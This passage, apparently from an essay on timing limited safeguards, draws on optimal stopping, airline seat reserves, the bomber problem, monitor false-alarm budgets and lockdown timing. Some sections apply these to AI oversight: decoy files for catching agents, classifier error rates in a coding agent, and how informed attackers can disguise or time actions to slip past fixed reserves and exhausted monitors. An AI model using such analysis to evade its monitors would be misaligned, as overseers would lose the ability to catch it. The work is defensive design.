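Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, where each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1 to 6 and w is 0.9. Setting S to zero in their formula gives the thresholds for a single-use safeguard. If the safeguard is certain to survive the year unused, its owner should wait for a 5 or a 6. If its chance of surviving is 80%, the owner should use it on a 3 or higher, at 50% on a 2 or higher, and at 20% on any roll. Rare high stakes make waiting more worthwhile. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and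 32, the owner of a safeguard with an 80% chance of surviving should wait for one of the top two faces instead of the top four.

A decoy password file for catching misbehaving AI agents is a safeguard of this kind, since agents may learn about it before it has caught anything. A constant risk of discovery lowers the threshold for using the decoy but is no reason to keep lowering it. The threshold should fall over time if the risk is growing, for example because the developer is about to release a model trained on documents that describe the decoy.

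### Triggers that false alarms use up

Every event discussed so far has been real. A false-alarm rate that Anthropic published in March 2026 illustrates the case where most are not. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a model called a classifier sorts the agent's actions into safe and dangerous, and approves or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work.

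Suppose the same classifier controlled a stop that could act only once. The chance that the stop is still ready after n harmless checks is 0.996<sup>n</sup>, which is 67% after 100 checks, about 13% after 500 and 2% after 1,000. This assumes that checks are independent. False alarms probably cluster in tasks that look suspicious, so some sessions would lose the stop within minutes and others would keep it much longer.

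Anthropic's classifier checks an agent's actions in two stages. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real ones and raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the classifier could stop the agent only once, a false alarm would use up that stop. The first stage alone would then be better for only the first two checks. After 50 harmless actions, it would have about a 1% chance of stopping a dangerous one, compared with 68% for both stages together.

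The classifier can act repeatedly. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The session stops and a person is called in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so a false alarm means one retry. Anthropic says this makes false alarms "survivable", and that ending the session at each one would be a serious problem for long tasks.

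False alarms also lower p. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier with these error rates raises about 48 false alarms for each real one, so p is roughly 2%. Waiting helps only if some alarms are more convincing than others, because otherwise the next alarm is no more likely to be real than this one. For a single-use stop, a second check before firing can therefore help more than any adjustment to the threshold.

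The false-alarm rate measured in testing may also be too low. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that watch AI-controlled robots for signs of failure, then stop and reset them. In one setting, a monitor tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs raised them in 9.68%, and acting on its alarms increased the cost of each completed task. At a 5% rate, a single-use trigger has an even chance of lasting about 13 successful runs; at 9.68%, fewer than seven. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers AI-agent monitors with guaranteed limits on false interventions, but notes that an intervention's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application.

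### Half as good as hindsight

Working backwards requires the full distribution of severities for every future event, which operators rarely have. The prophet inequality, which Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston published in the 1970s, compares a decision-maker who sees events one at a time with a "prophet" who sees them all in advance and always stops the worst. With less information, an operator can still set a single threshold before the first event and prevent, on average, at least half as much harm as the prophet would.

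One threshold that works is half the expected severity of the worst event. In the five-event case, this threshold is 0.417, and the safeguard prevents 0.699, or 84% of what it could prevent with hindsight. In the rare-disaster case, the threshold is about 317, so the safeguard waits for a disaster and does almost exactly as well as it could with hindsight.

The following proof is adapted from Zhang (2026), *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*. Let M be the severity of the worst event, let the threshold τ be half the expected value of M, and let q be the probability that at least one event's severity exceeds τ.

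1. The safeguard fires with probability q and prevents at least τ when it does, which contributes at least q × τ.
2. It also prevents whatever part of the event's severity lies above τ. When any given event arrives, the safeguard is still ready with probability at least 1 − q, and this does not depend on how severe the new event is.
3. The expected excess over τ, added up across all the events, is at least the expected value of M minus τ, which equals τ. The second contribution is therefore at least (1 − q) × τ.
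4. The two contributions add up to at least τ, half of what the prophet prevents.

No rule can always prevent more than half the harm that the prophet, who knows every severity in advance, would prevent. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) gives an example, shown here with a probability of 1%. The first event always has severity 1. The second has severity 100 with probability 1% and otherwise does no harm. Using the safeguard on either event prevents 1 unit of harm on average, while the prophet prevents 1.99.

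This example also shows why the guarantee is weaker for safety than it sounds. The two events together do 2 units of harm on average. The prophet lets through 0.01 units and the operator lets through 1, a hundred times as much. The guarantee allows the operator to miss half of the preventable harm, and that half can be nearly all of the harm that people suffer. Comparing averages also treats a certain small loss and a rare large one as equal, which most people responsible for safety would not do. If a loss of 100 would be beyond recovery, the operator should enter a larger number for it, and the rule will then keep the safeguard.

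A variant that Zhang describes handles disasters better. The operator draws the threshold at random from the distribution of the worst event, for example by using the worst event of a comparable past period. For any level of severity, the safeguard is then at least half as likely as the prophet to stop an event worse than that level. This guarantee is stronger than one about averages, which would let good performance on moderate events offset poor performance on the worst. The variant also needs very little data.

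The second step of the proof assumes that events are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* that there is no useful guarantee when events can be linked in arbitrary ways. They also study two simple links. If an unknown common amount is added to every severity, a rule with one threshold can secure 41% of the prophet's result, provided it acts at the last event if it hasn't acted earlier. If every severity is multiplied by an unknown common factor, no rule can guarantee more than 1/n of the prophet's result over n events, and the operator could match that by picking an event at random in advance. AI incidents seem closer to the second case. An agent that is more capable than its developers realise makes every incident worse, so the first alarming incident may look like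 the worst to expect when it is only typical of those to come.

When events are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a falling threshold improves on a fixed one even if the operator knows only the expected severity of the worst event. In *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) start the threshold at that value and lower it linearly to zero by the end of the period. This guarantees at least 69% of what an operator who foresaw every event would achieve on average. A threshold that falls slowly at first and faster towards the end guarantees 74.2%. Knowing the full distribution would raise this guarantee only to about 74.5%.

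### When nobody knows how bad events can be

With a new kind of system, even the expected severity of the worst event may be a guess. The secretary problem describes this situation. Martin Gardner's February 1960 column in *Scientific American* made the problem widely known (Ferguson, 1989, *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*). An employer interviews n applicants in random order, can rank those seen so far but knows nothing about the rest, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% (1/e) and then take the next applicant who beats all the earlier ones. This finds the best applicant about 37% of the time.

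*Prophet Inequalities for I.I.D. Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (2018) shows that if values are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, the strategy secures, on average, at least 1/e of what a prophet who knew every value in advance would get, without needing any estimate of severity.

For a safeguard, however, the strategy means leaving the system unprotected for the first 37% of events. In the case of rare disasters, there is a 31% chance that at least one falls in that stretch. If the operator can rank events by small differences between them, the strategy prevents about 277 units on average, compared with 634 for an operator who knows what a disaster looks like. Some of the shortfall occurs because the safeguard fires at a minor event that happens to be the worst so far.

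Part of the trouble is that the original goal counts the second-best applicant as worth nothing. *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs* (Bearden, 2006) instead bases the employer's reward on the chosen applicant's actual quality. If qualities are evenly spread, the employer should pass over only about √n of the n applicants. With 100 applicants, skipping nine gives an average quality of 0.905, whereas skipping 37 gives 0.802. This result doesn't support firing a safeguard early where rare disasters are the main concern, because evenly spread severities don't include them. Bearden also cites experiments in which people stopped searching sooner than the classic strategy recommends, and asks whether the classic problem's all-or-nothing reward explains that. If it doesn't, operators left to their own judgement may tend to spend safeguards too soon.

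Most operators have an estimate that may be wrong. For them, Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, propose a compromise in three phases. In the first phase, the safeguard lets every event pass. In the second, it fires only at an event that is the worst so far and exceeds a threshold based on the estimate. In the third, it fires at any event that is the worst so far. The operator chooses how much to rely on the estimate by setting the lengths of the phases. For example, if the first phase covers 8% of the period and the second lasts until 77%, the rule secures about 66% of the prophet's result when the estimate is right and 20% when it is completely wrong.

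All of these strategies let early events pass to learn how severe events can be. An employer can learn how good applicants can be only from the applicants themselves, but a safety team has other sources, such as incident records from other companies or attacks staged in a test environment. It can therefore keep the safeguard active from the first day and set the threshold high enough that only an event worse than those on record will trigger it. This approach depends on the record being a good guide, and it may not be, because a more capable model can cause incidents unlike any that came before.

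## How should a limited number of interventions be divided?

An operator with several uses of a safeguard can risk one on a doubtful event, since others remain. But minor events usually far outnumber severe ones, so an operator who responds to events in order of arrival will soon have used most of the interventions on minor ones. Reserving some uses for severe events prevents this. The best size for the reserve depends mostly on how many severe events are likely, and how much it helps depends mostly on whether the operator can recognise them.

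### The last seats on the plane

Airlines faced this problem in the early 1970s. According to McGill and van Ryzin's *Revenue Management* (1999), a survey of the field, the British airline BOAC offered cheap "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least three weeks ahead. These fares filled seats that would otherwise have flown empty, but an early passenger could also take a seat that someone else would have paid full fare for the day before departure. Holding back a fixed percentage of seats did not work on every flight, because booking habits varied too much with the route, season and time of day.

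Ken Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed a rule in a 1972 paper, since reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005). The airline should sell a discount seat only while the fare exceeds what it expects to earn by keeping the seat. Let D be the number of high-value claims still to come, H the value of meeting one of them, and L the value of meeting a low-value claim now. Littlewood's rule is to keep a k-th unit in reserve while

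P(D ≥ k) × H > L.

If a full fare is £300 and a discount fare is £100, the airline should hold back another seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is above one in three. The first seat held back will very probably sell at full fare and the twentieth probably won't, so at some point the left-hand side drops below L and the reserve is large enough. For an operator with one unit left, this is the earlier rule for a single-use safeguard, applied to a minor event that is certainly real.

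### Ten investigations a week

Suppose a security team can investigate ten alerts a week. About 60 minor alerts arrive each week, and investigating one prevents 1 unit of harm. Severe alerts arrive independently at an average of 3 a week, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and investigating one prevents 20 units. For now, suppose the team can tell the two kinds apart on sight.

If the team investigates alerts in the order they arrive, it gets to 10 out of about 63, so it investigates about 16% of the severe ones and prevents about 19 units of harm. Under Littlewood's rule, it should keep an investigation in reserve while the chance of needing it for a severe alert is above 1/20, or 5%. The chance of six or more severe alerts in a week is 8.4%, and the chance of seven or more is 3.4%, so the team should reserve six.

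| Investigations reserved | Chance the last one is needed | Severe alerts investigated | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 32% | 28.0 |
| 2 | 80.1% | 58% | 43.0 |
| 3 | 57.7% | 78% | 53.6 |
| 4 | 35.3% | 89% | 59.6 |
| 5 | 18.5% | 96% | 62.3 |
| 6 | 8.4% | 98% | 63.0 |
| 7 | 3.4% | 99% | 62.7 |
| 10 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 60.0 |

These figures assume the worst order for the team, in which minor alerts use up their share before the first severe alert arrives. Even so, the reserve more than triples the harm prevented. Reserving too many investigations makes little difference here. A team that ignored all minor alerts would lose only 3 units, while one that reserved three investigations, the average number of severe alerts per week, would lose more than 9.

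The best reserve depends only weakly on how bad severe alerts are. If each were worth 100 units instead of 20, the team should reserve eight investigations, and if each were worth only 5, it should reserve four. The number of severe alerts matters more. If they averaged 6 a week instead of 3, the team should reserve all ten.

That number may be hard to estimate. McGill and van Ryzin explain that airline booking records understate demand because they omit passengers who asked for a fare after the airline had closed it. A security team has the same problem if it counts only the severe alerts that its investigators have confirmed. If it investigated alerts first come, first served, it would confirm about one severe alert every two weeks. If it took that as the true rate, it would reserve two investigations, and severe alerts would still often go uninvestigated. The team's records would improve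 as it investigated more severe alerts, and they would improve faster if it also investigated a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise ignore.

Clustering also changes how many investigations the team should reserve. Littlewood's rule assumes that claims arrive one at a time, but a single incident can set off several alerts. Suppose severe alerts come in groups of three, averaging one group a week, and each alert needs its own investigation. The weekly average is still 3, but the chance of three or more groups is 8.0%, so the team should reserve nine investigations. If investigating one alert exposed the whole incident, the team would need far fewer.

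Littlewood's rule maximises the average result. McGill and van Ryzin argue that this suits airlines because they make millions of booking decisions a year, so good and bad luck even out. The security team gets only about 150 severe alerts a year, and missing one might ruin the company. As with a single-use safeguard, the team can account for this by giving such an alert a larger value, though it can never reserve more than its ten investigations.

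### When severe alerts look minor

The reserve covers 98% of severe alerts only because the team recognises them. If half of the severe alerts looked minor, the team would see an average of 1.5 obviously severe alerts a week and about 61.5 that look minor. Since 1.5 of those 61.5 would really be severe, an apparently minor alert would be worth 1.46 units on average, which makes investigating one more attractive than before.

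Both changes shrink the reserve. The chance of three or more obviously severe alerts is 19.1%, so the third reserved investigation is worth 3.8 units. The chance of four or more is 6.6%, so the fourth is worth 1.3 units, less than investigating an alert that looks minor. The team should therefore reserve three investigations and use the other seven on alerts that look minor.

It would then investigate 94% of the obviously severe alerts but only 11% of the disguised ones, or 53% of severe alerts overall, and prevent about 38 units of harm. Keeping the old reserve of six would also investigate 53% of severe alerts but prevent about 36 units. Adjusting the reserve therefore recovers very little of the 25 units lost through misclassification. Recovering most of the loss requires recognising more of the severe alerts.

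Labelling some minor alerts severe does much less damage than missing half of the severe ones, provided the extra alerts still fit within the investigation budget. Suppose the team recognises every severe alert but also labels a tenth of minor ones severe. About nine alerts a week now look severe, and the team should reserve all ten investigations for them. It would investigate 91% of the truly severe alerts and prevent about 60 units, close to the original 63. If half the minor alerts looked severe, however, the team would have 33 such alerts and only ten investigations, so its coverage of truly severe alerts would fall to about 30%.

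### Why the reserve should shrink during the week

When six investigations are reserved for severe alerts, about three go unused in an average week. They are worth keeping on Monday, but they lose most of their value by Friday because less time remains for another severe alert to arrive.

The team can recover some of this by applying Littlewood's rule again each morning. If alerts arrive evenly over five working days, then on Tuesday morning the team expects 2.4 further severe alerts that week and should reserve five investigations. It should reserve four on Wednesday, three on Thursday and two on Friday. It should release the last reserved investigation about 40 minutes before the end of a 40-hour week.

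The original rule also assumes that all the low-value claims come first, as discount bookings roughly do. But minor alerts arrive throughout the week, so an investigation withheld from one on Monday can still go to another on Friday. A fully worked-out plan would therefore hold back more than six investigations on Monday and release them faster towards the end of the week. The simpler method may be good enough, though. McGill and van Ryzin describe a 1976 simulation by Mayer in which Littlewood's rule, used more than once before departure, performed as well as a more complex method that allowed both kinds of booking to arrive in any order.

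The team doesn't need a forecast if minor alerts can wait until Friday afternoon. It can investigate severe alerts as they arrive, then use its remaining investigations on the minor ones. This prevents about 67 units, as much as a team that knew on Monday how many severe alerts were coming. A reserve is most useful when the operator has to decide immediately, for example when an AI agent is about to run a command.

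Severity usually varies continuously rather than falling into two classes. For this case, *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) restates equations that Albright published in 1974, which give each number of remaining uses its own trigger threshold. The thresholds are lower when more uses remain, and they all reach zero at the deadline. If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ten events are expected before the deadline, the threshold is 0.83 with one use left and 0.73 with two. If only two events are expected, the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.27. The difference is larger near the end, when the operator may not need the second use for anything else.

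### How much to spend on each event

In Littlewood's rule, each intervention is a single unit that deals with one event. Often the operator must also decide how much effort to put into each event, such as whether to assign two reviewers or five. Each addition usually helps less than the one before, and effort used on one event is unavailable for the next.

The classic model is the bomber problem, which Klinger and Brown posed in 1968. A bomber carries n missiles and has t hours left to fly. In each hour, an enemy plane appears with probability r. If the bomber fires k missiles at it, the bomber survives the encounter with probability 1 − q<sup>k</sup>, where q is the chance that one missile misses. The aim is to maximise the chance of arriving. Unlike the rules for dividing investigations, this model includes the risk that one failure ends the flight and makes any saved missiles useless.

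Working backwards gives the best chance of arriving, P(n, t):

P(n, t) = (1 − r) × P(n, t − 1) + r × max<sub>k</sub> [(1 − q<sup>k</sup>) × P(n − k, t − 1)],

with P(n, 0) = 1. The first term covers an hour without an attack. The second covers an hour with one, and picks the number of missiles that best balances surviving now against surviving later.

Suppose a bomber has five missiles, each of which hits half the time, and an enemy has just appeared. If there is a 50% chance of one more attack before landing, the bomber should fire three missiles and keep two, which gives it a 77% chance of arriving. If the chance of another attack is 10%, it should fire four, and if the chance is 1%, it should fire all five.

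Researchers expected the best strategy to have three properties:

- **A:** the less time remains, the more missiles the bomber should fire.
- **B:** the more missiles it has, the more it should fire.
- **C:** the more missiles it has, the more it should keep.

In each case "more" means "at least as many". *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem* (Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2010) credits Klinger and Brown with posing A and B, and Simons and Yao with first stating C formally in 1990. Samuel had proved A for whole missiles in 1970, with an argument that also proves C. *On Optimal Allocation of a Continuous Resource Using an Iterative Approach* (Bartroff, Goldstein and colleagues, 2010) proves A and C for ammunition that the bomber can divide into any amount. B was still open in 2011.

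B is false, at least in the version with hourly steps. Weber reports in *Unsolved Problems in OR* that an exhaustive computer search in 2016 found 41 exceptions among nearly a million combinations of q and r. In one, each missile misses with probability 0.829, an enemy appears in any hour with probability 0.830, and six hours remain. A bomber with 87 missiles should fire 17 at the present enemy, but a bomber with 88 should fire only 16. The search doesn't settle the versions in which enemies can appear at any moment. B remains a good rule of thumb because the exceptions are very rare and this one is slight.

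In the related fighter problem, the aim is instead to shoot down as many enemies as possible in a fixed time. *The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) considers two extremes. An "invincible" fighter survives every encounter, while a "frail" one dies if it fails to destroy the enemy.

| Property | Bomber | Invincible fighter | Frail fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fire more as time runs out | Proved | Proved | Proved |
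| B: fire more with a larger stock | False with hourly steps | Proved | False |
| C: keep more with a larger stock | Proved | Proved | Proved |

For the frail fighter, B can fail with as few as five missiles. If each hits half the time and plenty of flying time remains, the fighter should fire three missiles from a stock of four, but only two from a stock of five. With a fifth missile, it is worth saving three for another serious fight.

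Most intervention budgets resemble the invincible fighter's, because an operator who fails to prevent one incident can still deal with the next. All three properties then hold, so a team whose budget grows should use at least as many interventions on the present event as before and keep at least as many for later. Where one failure could end everything, the operator should work out the division case by case, since a larger budget may call for a smaller response now.

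Sometimes the best response is to spend everything. Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn showed that this is right for small enough stocks when the bomber can divide its ammunition freely, and Bartroff (2011), in *A Proof of the Bomber Problem's Spend-It-All Conjecture*, found the exact boundary. Suppose that any enemy the bomber fails to destroy will shoot it down, and let t now be the number of further enemies expected. The bomber should fire its whole stock x when

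x ≤ ln(1 + 1/t).

One unit of x is enough ammunition to cut the enemy's chance of surviving by a factor of about 2.7. If each missile hits half the time, the limit up to which the bomber should fire its whole stock is one missile when one further enemy is expected, about 3.5 when 0.1 are expected, and about 6.7 when 0.01 are. For stocks between one and two times the limit, the bomber should fire the average of the limit and its stock. With five missiles and 0.1 enemies expected, it should fire about 4.2, close to the four missiles in the worked example. An operator near the end of a dangerous period can therefore use all of a small budget on one event, but should keep part of a large one even when another event is unlikely.

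### Monitors that use up their false alarms

In the cases so far, a safeguard's budget falls only when it acts. But some monitors lose their ability to raise an alarm because they have made many checks and found nothing.

This can happen when an operator limits false alarms statistically. Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent's logs every hour and raises an alarm if the activity is unusual enough for a well-behaved agent. If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, a thousand hours of normal activity will produce about 50 false alarms. The operator could instead divide a fixed total risk of a false alarm among all the checks, but the monitor may run indefinitely, so the share for each new check must eventually become tiny.

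Online false discovery control is a less strict alternative. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among alarms raised so far, without needing to know how many checks will follow. In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed an early method, alpha-investing, which controls a closely related measure. The monitor starts with an allowance, such as 0.05. If a check with false-alarm risk *a* finds nothing, the allowance falls by *a*/(1 − *a*). If the check raises an alarm, the allowance grows by a fixed amount, such as 0.05.

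Suppose the monitor uses a tenth of its remaining allowance on each check, its readings normally follow a bell curve, and an attack raises them by three standard deviations. On the first check, the monitor would detect the attack 66% of the time. After 50 checks without an alarm, the allowance has fallen by more than 99% and the detection rate is 15%. After 100 checks, the rate is 1.6%. The monitor is still running, but its alarm threshold is now so high that it will almost certainly miss the attack, a condition statisticians call alpha-death.

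Using less of the allowance on each check delays the problem but weakens detection from the start. Any alarm, even a false one, restores the allowance, because the method cannot distinguish correct alarms from false ones. This creates a second weakness in which a monitor that has correctly flagged many obvious problems can build up a large allowance and then raise a burst of false alarms without exceeding its overall limit.

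One remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old checks and alarms, so that the limit applies mainly to recent performance. The operator then gives up the guarantee over the monitor's whole life, which seems a reasonable trade for a safeguard that may have to wait months for a severe event. Another remedy is to use the allowance only on risky activity, such as an agent's request for new permissions, and let routine actions pass without a formal test.

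A limit set as a share of traffic is not used up in this way. For example, Pramod and colleagues set a 10% budget, so the number of false alarms allowed grows with the number of runs. The drawback is a steady flow of false alarms to reviewers, who can handle only so many.

### When an opponent chooses the events

These rules all rely on severe events occurring at random. But an attacker who knows how the defender divides the interventions can choose a kind of attack or a time that they don't cover.

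Hospitals face a modest version of this problem in catching employees who look at patients' records without a good reason. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Get Your Workload in Order* that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open electronic records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. An alert might mean that a nurse has opened the record of a colleague who is also a patient. Nearly all alerts have innocent explanations, and the privacy officers can investigate only a small fraction of them.

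If officers rank the types of alert by how much harm a real violation would do and investigate them in that order until time runs out, an employee who knows the ranking can choose a type of violation that the officers never reach.

Randomising which alerts are investigated first can reduce losses. Suppose the hospital gets ten alerts a day of each of two types, A and B, and its officers have time to investigate ten in total. The hospital loses 3 units from an undetected type A violation and 2 from an undetected type B violation. If the officers always start with A, an informed employee uses B and the hospital loses 2. If they start with A on 60% of days, chosen at random, the expected loss is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 through A and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through B. The employee can no longer gain by choosing one type over the other, and the hospital's expected loss falls by 40% with no extra investigations.

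Randomising can also deter the violation. Suppose the employee gains whatever the hospital loses, but loses 6 units if caught. Against the fixed order, the employee is certain to gain 2 units by a violation through B. Against the random order, the employee can expect to lose 2.4 units through A or 1.2 through B, and so does better to leave the records alone. This works even if the employee knows the 60% figure, as long as nobody outside the team can predict which type comes first on a given day.

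Yan and colleagues built a larger version of this game. The auditor first chooses a set of orders for investigating the alert types, the probability of using each order, and a cap on the time spent on each type. Each potential attacker sees this policy and then picks the most profitable target, or none. Like reserves, the caps stop one common type of alert from using up the whole budget. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when there is only one order and the auditor only sets the caps, so the method searches for a good approximation.

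The randomised policy did significantly better than policies that ignored the attackers' reactions, both on six weeks of Vanderbilt's access logs and on a public set of 1,000 credit card applications. This supports randomising against an informed attacker, but the attackers were simulated and behaved exactly as the model assumed. The experiments therefore could not show whether real employees would learn the policy or respond to it as carefully.

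Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, gave the attacker more information and let the game continue over time. In each period, the attacker sees which alerts the defender has yet to investigate, knows the defender's policy, and chooses which attacks to launch. The defender then chooses which alerts to investigate without knowing which came from attacks. This attacker can wait for a day when the backlog is large and the defender has less capacity for new alerts.

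In each round of training, one program learns the best attack against the current defence, and another learns the best defence against the current attacks. The method adds both to a growing collection, then works out how the defender should mix its collected policies at random. Tong and colleagues tested the method on network intrusion detection and fraud detection. The resulting defence was significantly more effective than the alternatives against the informed attacker, and remained more effective in nearly all cases when some of the assumptions about the attacker were wrong. The second result is more useful in practice, because a defender rarely knows how many attacks an opponent can make.

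By the same reasoning, the weekly reserve is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the security team's rules and can make a severe attack look minor. Under first come, first served, the ten investigations run out on Monday afternoon, so the attacker strikes on Tuesday and goes undetected. The same attack also succeeds against the fixed reserve, because the four investigations open to minor-looking alerts are gone by Monday lunchtime and the disguised attack never qualifies for the other six. If the team releases the reserve on a known schedule, the attacker can plan around it.

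If the team instead chose ten alerts at random from the whole week's, each disguised attack would have about a 16% chance of being investigated, whenever it came. First come, first served covers the same share of severe alerts when events are random, but random selection also prevents the attacker from lowering the chance of investigation by waiting. The team can combine the two methods by reserving three investigations for obviously severe alerts and choosing the other seven at random from the rest. A disguised attack would then have about an 11% chance of being investigated, and the team would still cover most of the undisguised severe alerts.

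## When is it better to act early than to wait?

The rules for saving a safeguard are based on the assumption that using it now does not change what happens later. That is reasonable for two unrelated car crashes, but not for a fire, because a small fire left burning to save the extinguisher for a large one may grow into the large one.

### Adding the harm that early action prevents

The basic rule was to act when p × h, the harm that acting now is expected to prevent, exceeds v(k), the value of keeping the safeguard with k events still to come. But early action can also prevent later harm, by stopping an event from growing or from setting off others. Let g be the average amount of that later harm if the present event is real. The rule becomes to act when

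p × (h + g) > v(k).

Suppose a warehouse has one fire extinguisher and can't replace it for a month. A fire starts in a waste bin, where it will do $2,000 of damage. It has a 20% chance of spreading to the shelves, where it would do another $100,000 of damage and be too big for an extinguisher. That makes g $20,000, so using the extinguisher now prevents $22,000 of harm on average. Keeping it is worth $5,000, because there is a 10% chance of a separate fire during the month in which it would save $50,000. The staff should therefore use it now, although under the basic rule, which leaves out g, they would let the bin burn. Using it now is better whenever the chance of spreading is above 3%.

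The choice depends largely on whether the safeguard would still work after the event has grown. If the extinguisher could put out some shelf fires, keeping it would be worth more, because the staff could wait to see whether the fire spread. In this example, waiting is better only if the extinguisher would stop more than 90% of shelf fires.

The extra term also means that weaker evidence can justify acting. If the staff see smoke but no flames, and an extinguisher would be useless against a fire on the shelves, they should use it once the chance of a real fire exceeds 23%. If they counted only the damage to the bin, they would not be justified in using it even if they were certain there was a fire.

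The value of g can also be negative, because early action sometimes makes later events worse. For example, an attacker may learn what sets off an alarm. In epidemics, early action can make later events better or worse.

### A lockdown that can happen only once

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, modeled a government that can restrict contact between people once, for a limited number of days. The government wants to lower the peak, the largest share of the population infectious at the same time, because hospitals are under most strain then. People start out susceptible, become infectious, then recover and are immune. Early in the epidemic, each infectious person infects three others. People stay infectious for 14 days on average. These values roughly fit Covid-19 in early 2020.

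For an intervention of any given length, there is provably a single best policy. The government waits while infections grow, then restricts contact just enough that each infectious person infects one other. The number of infectious people stays level while the number who can still catch the disease falls. Finally, the government stops all transmission, so that infectious people recover without infecting anyone. The calculated best 28-day intervention starts when nearly 14% of the population is infectious, holds infections level for about 17 days, and then fully suppresses transmission for about 11. A very short intervention should consist of suppression alone.

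This policy lowers the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. Nobody could carry it out exactly, since it requires perfect information and constant adjustment of people's contacts, but a well-chosen fixed restriction does almost as well. Under either policy, infections later rise again to a second peak as high as the first. If there is no second peak, the government acted too late, because an earlier start would have lowered the first peak in exchange for a small rebound.

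The timing has to be almost exact, because infections are growing fast at the best moment to start. Morris and colleagues found that starting a week late barely reduces the peak. Starting a week early does less harm. It leads to a large second peak, but that peak is later and lower because some people have become immune in the meantime. The figures below come from solving their equations for the simplest intervention, a complete 28-day shutdown of transmission.

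| When the shutdown starts | Most people infectious at once | People infected in total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 94% |
| One week early | 23% | 92% |
| At the best time for the peak | 16% | 90% |
| One week late | 26% | 85% |
| At the height of the uncontrolled epidemic | 30% | 81% |

A government that wants to minimise total infections should start its shutdown about two weeks later than one that wants to minimise the peak. An epidemic begins to shrink when each infectious person infects fewer than one other on average, which in this model happens once two-thirds of the population has caught the disease. But in an uncontrolled epidemic, 30% of people are infectious at that point, and they go on to infect most of those who haven't yet caught it. A shutdown then prevents many of these infections, but it comes too late to lower the peak.

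A much earlier shutdown does little for either aim. Nearly everyone is still susceptible when it ends, so the epidemic resumes almost as if nothing had happened.

*Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (Britton and Leskelä, 2022) models a 20-day lockdown that cuts transmission by 75%, for a disease with a five-day infectious period. If the lockdown starts at the best time, just before day 24, 75.8% of people eventually catch the disease, compared with 94.0% without one. Starting too early is about as bad as starting too late. Even making the lockdown longer can increase total infections if the extra days come at the start. When it begins seven days sooner and ends on the same day, 90.7% of people catch the disease. But extending the lockdown at the end never increases the total.

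A policy with the same overall cost as this lockdown, but designed to lower the peak, starts on day 17 and lasts about 37 days, with milder restrictions. It keeps the peak to 7.5% of people infected at once, but 84.3% eventually catch the disease. The 20-day lockdown leads to fewer total infections, but its peak is 28.9%, only slightly below the 30.0% of an uncontrolled epidemic.

A strict early intervention against an epidemic can lead to a higher second peak than a mild one. In *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for the second peak after a one-time intervention. The second peak is lower when more people catch the disease and recover during the intervention, and a strict early intervention prevents most of those infections while it lasts. Even so, the total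 number of infections is always lower than with no intervention.

These results depend on the government having only one chance to intervene and nothing better to wait for. Britton and Leskelä note that the best policy could be quite different if a vaccine were on its way, because infections postponed until then might never happen. Their model also can't represent eliminating a disease locally, as New Zealand and Taiwan did for a time with Covid-19. Acting early also leaves a government time to correct its course before infections peak.

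Morris and colleagues advise governments to act early and strongly in an epidemic rather than aim for the theoretical best moment. They also suggest keeping a mild restriction in place throughout. Reducing transmission by 25% slows the growth of infections, so mistiming the stronger measure by a week does less damage. Any time-limited measure, including a pause in AI development, is hard to time when the problem is growing quickly.

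### Saving the public's patience

In early March 2020, British officials worried that people might tire of restrictions and stop following them just as the epidemic reached its worst. Chris Whitty, the government's chief medical officer, told a press conference on 9 March that it was too soon for a lockdown and that going "too early" was risky (Harvey, 2020, *Behavioral Fatigue*).

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later gave evidence that Whitty and the chief scientific adviser had both warned him repeatedly about "behavioural fatigue". The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit, quotes him as saying they also warned of "bounceback", a return of infections after restrictions ended.

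There was little evidence that people would tire of a lockdown. According to RealKM's *nudge theory is a poor substitute for hard science*, the government's behavioural advisers had been non-committal on 4 March about how people would respond to one. More than 600 behavioural economists then signed a letter questioning the evidence for fatigue. By late 2020, no adviser or department had admitted to being the source of the idea.

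Bounceback, a rise in infections after restrictions end, was a better-founded worry, since the epidemic models predict it after any early, time-limited intervention. But it is a much weaker reason to wait if the government can extend the restrictions or impose them again. England's first lockdown did not use up the government's ability to impose another, since further national lockdowns followed in November 2020 and January 2021.

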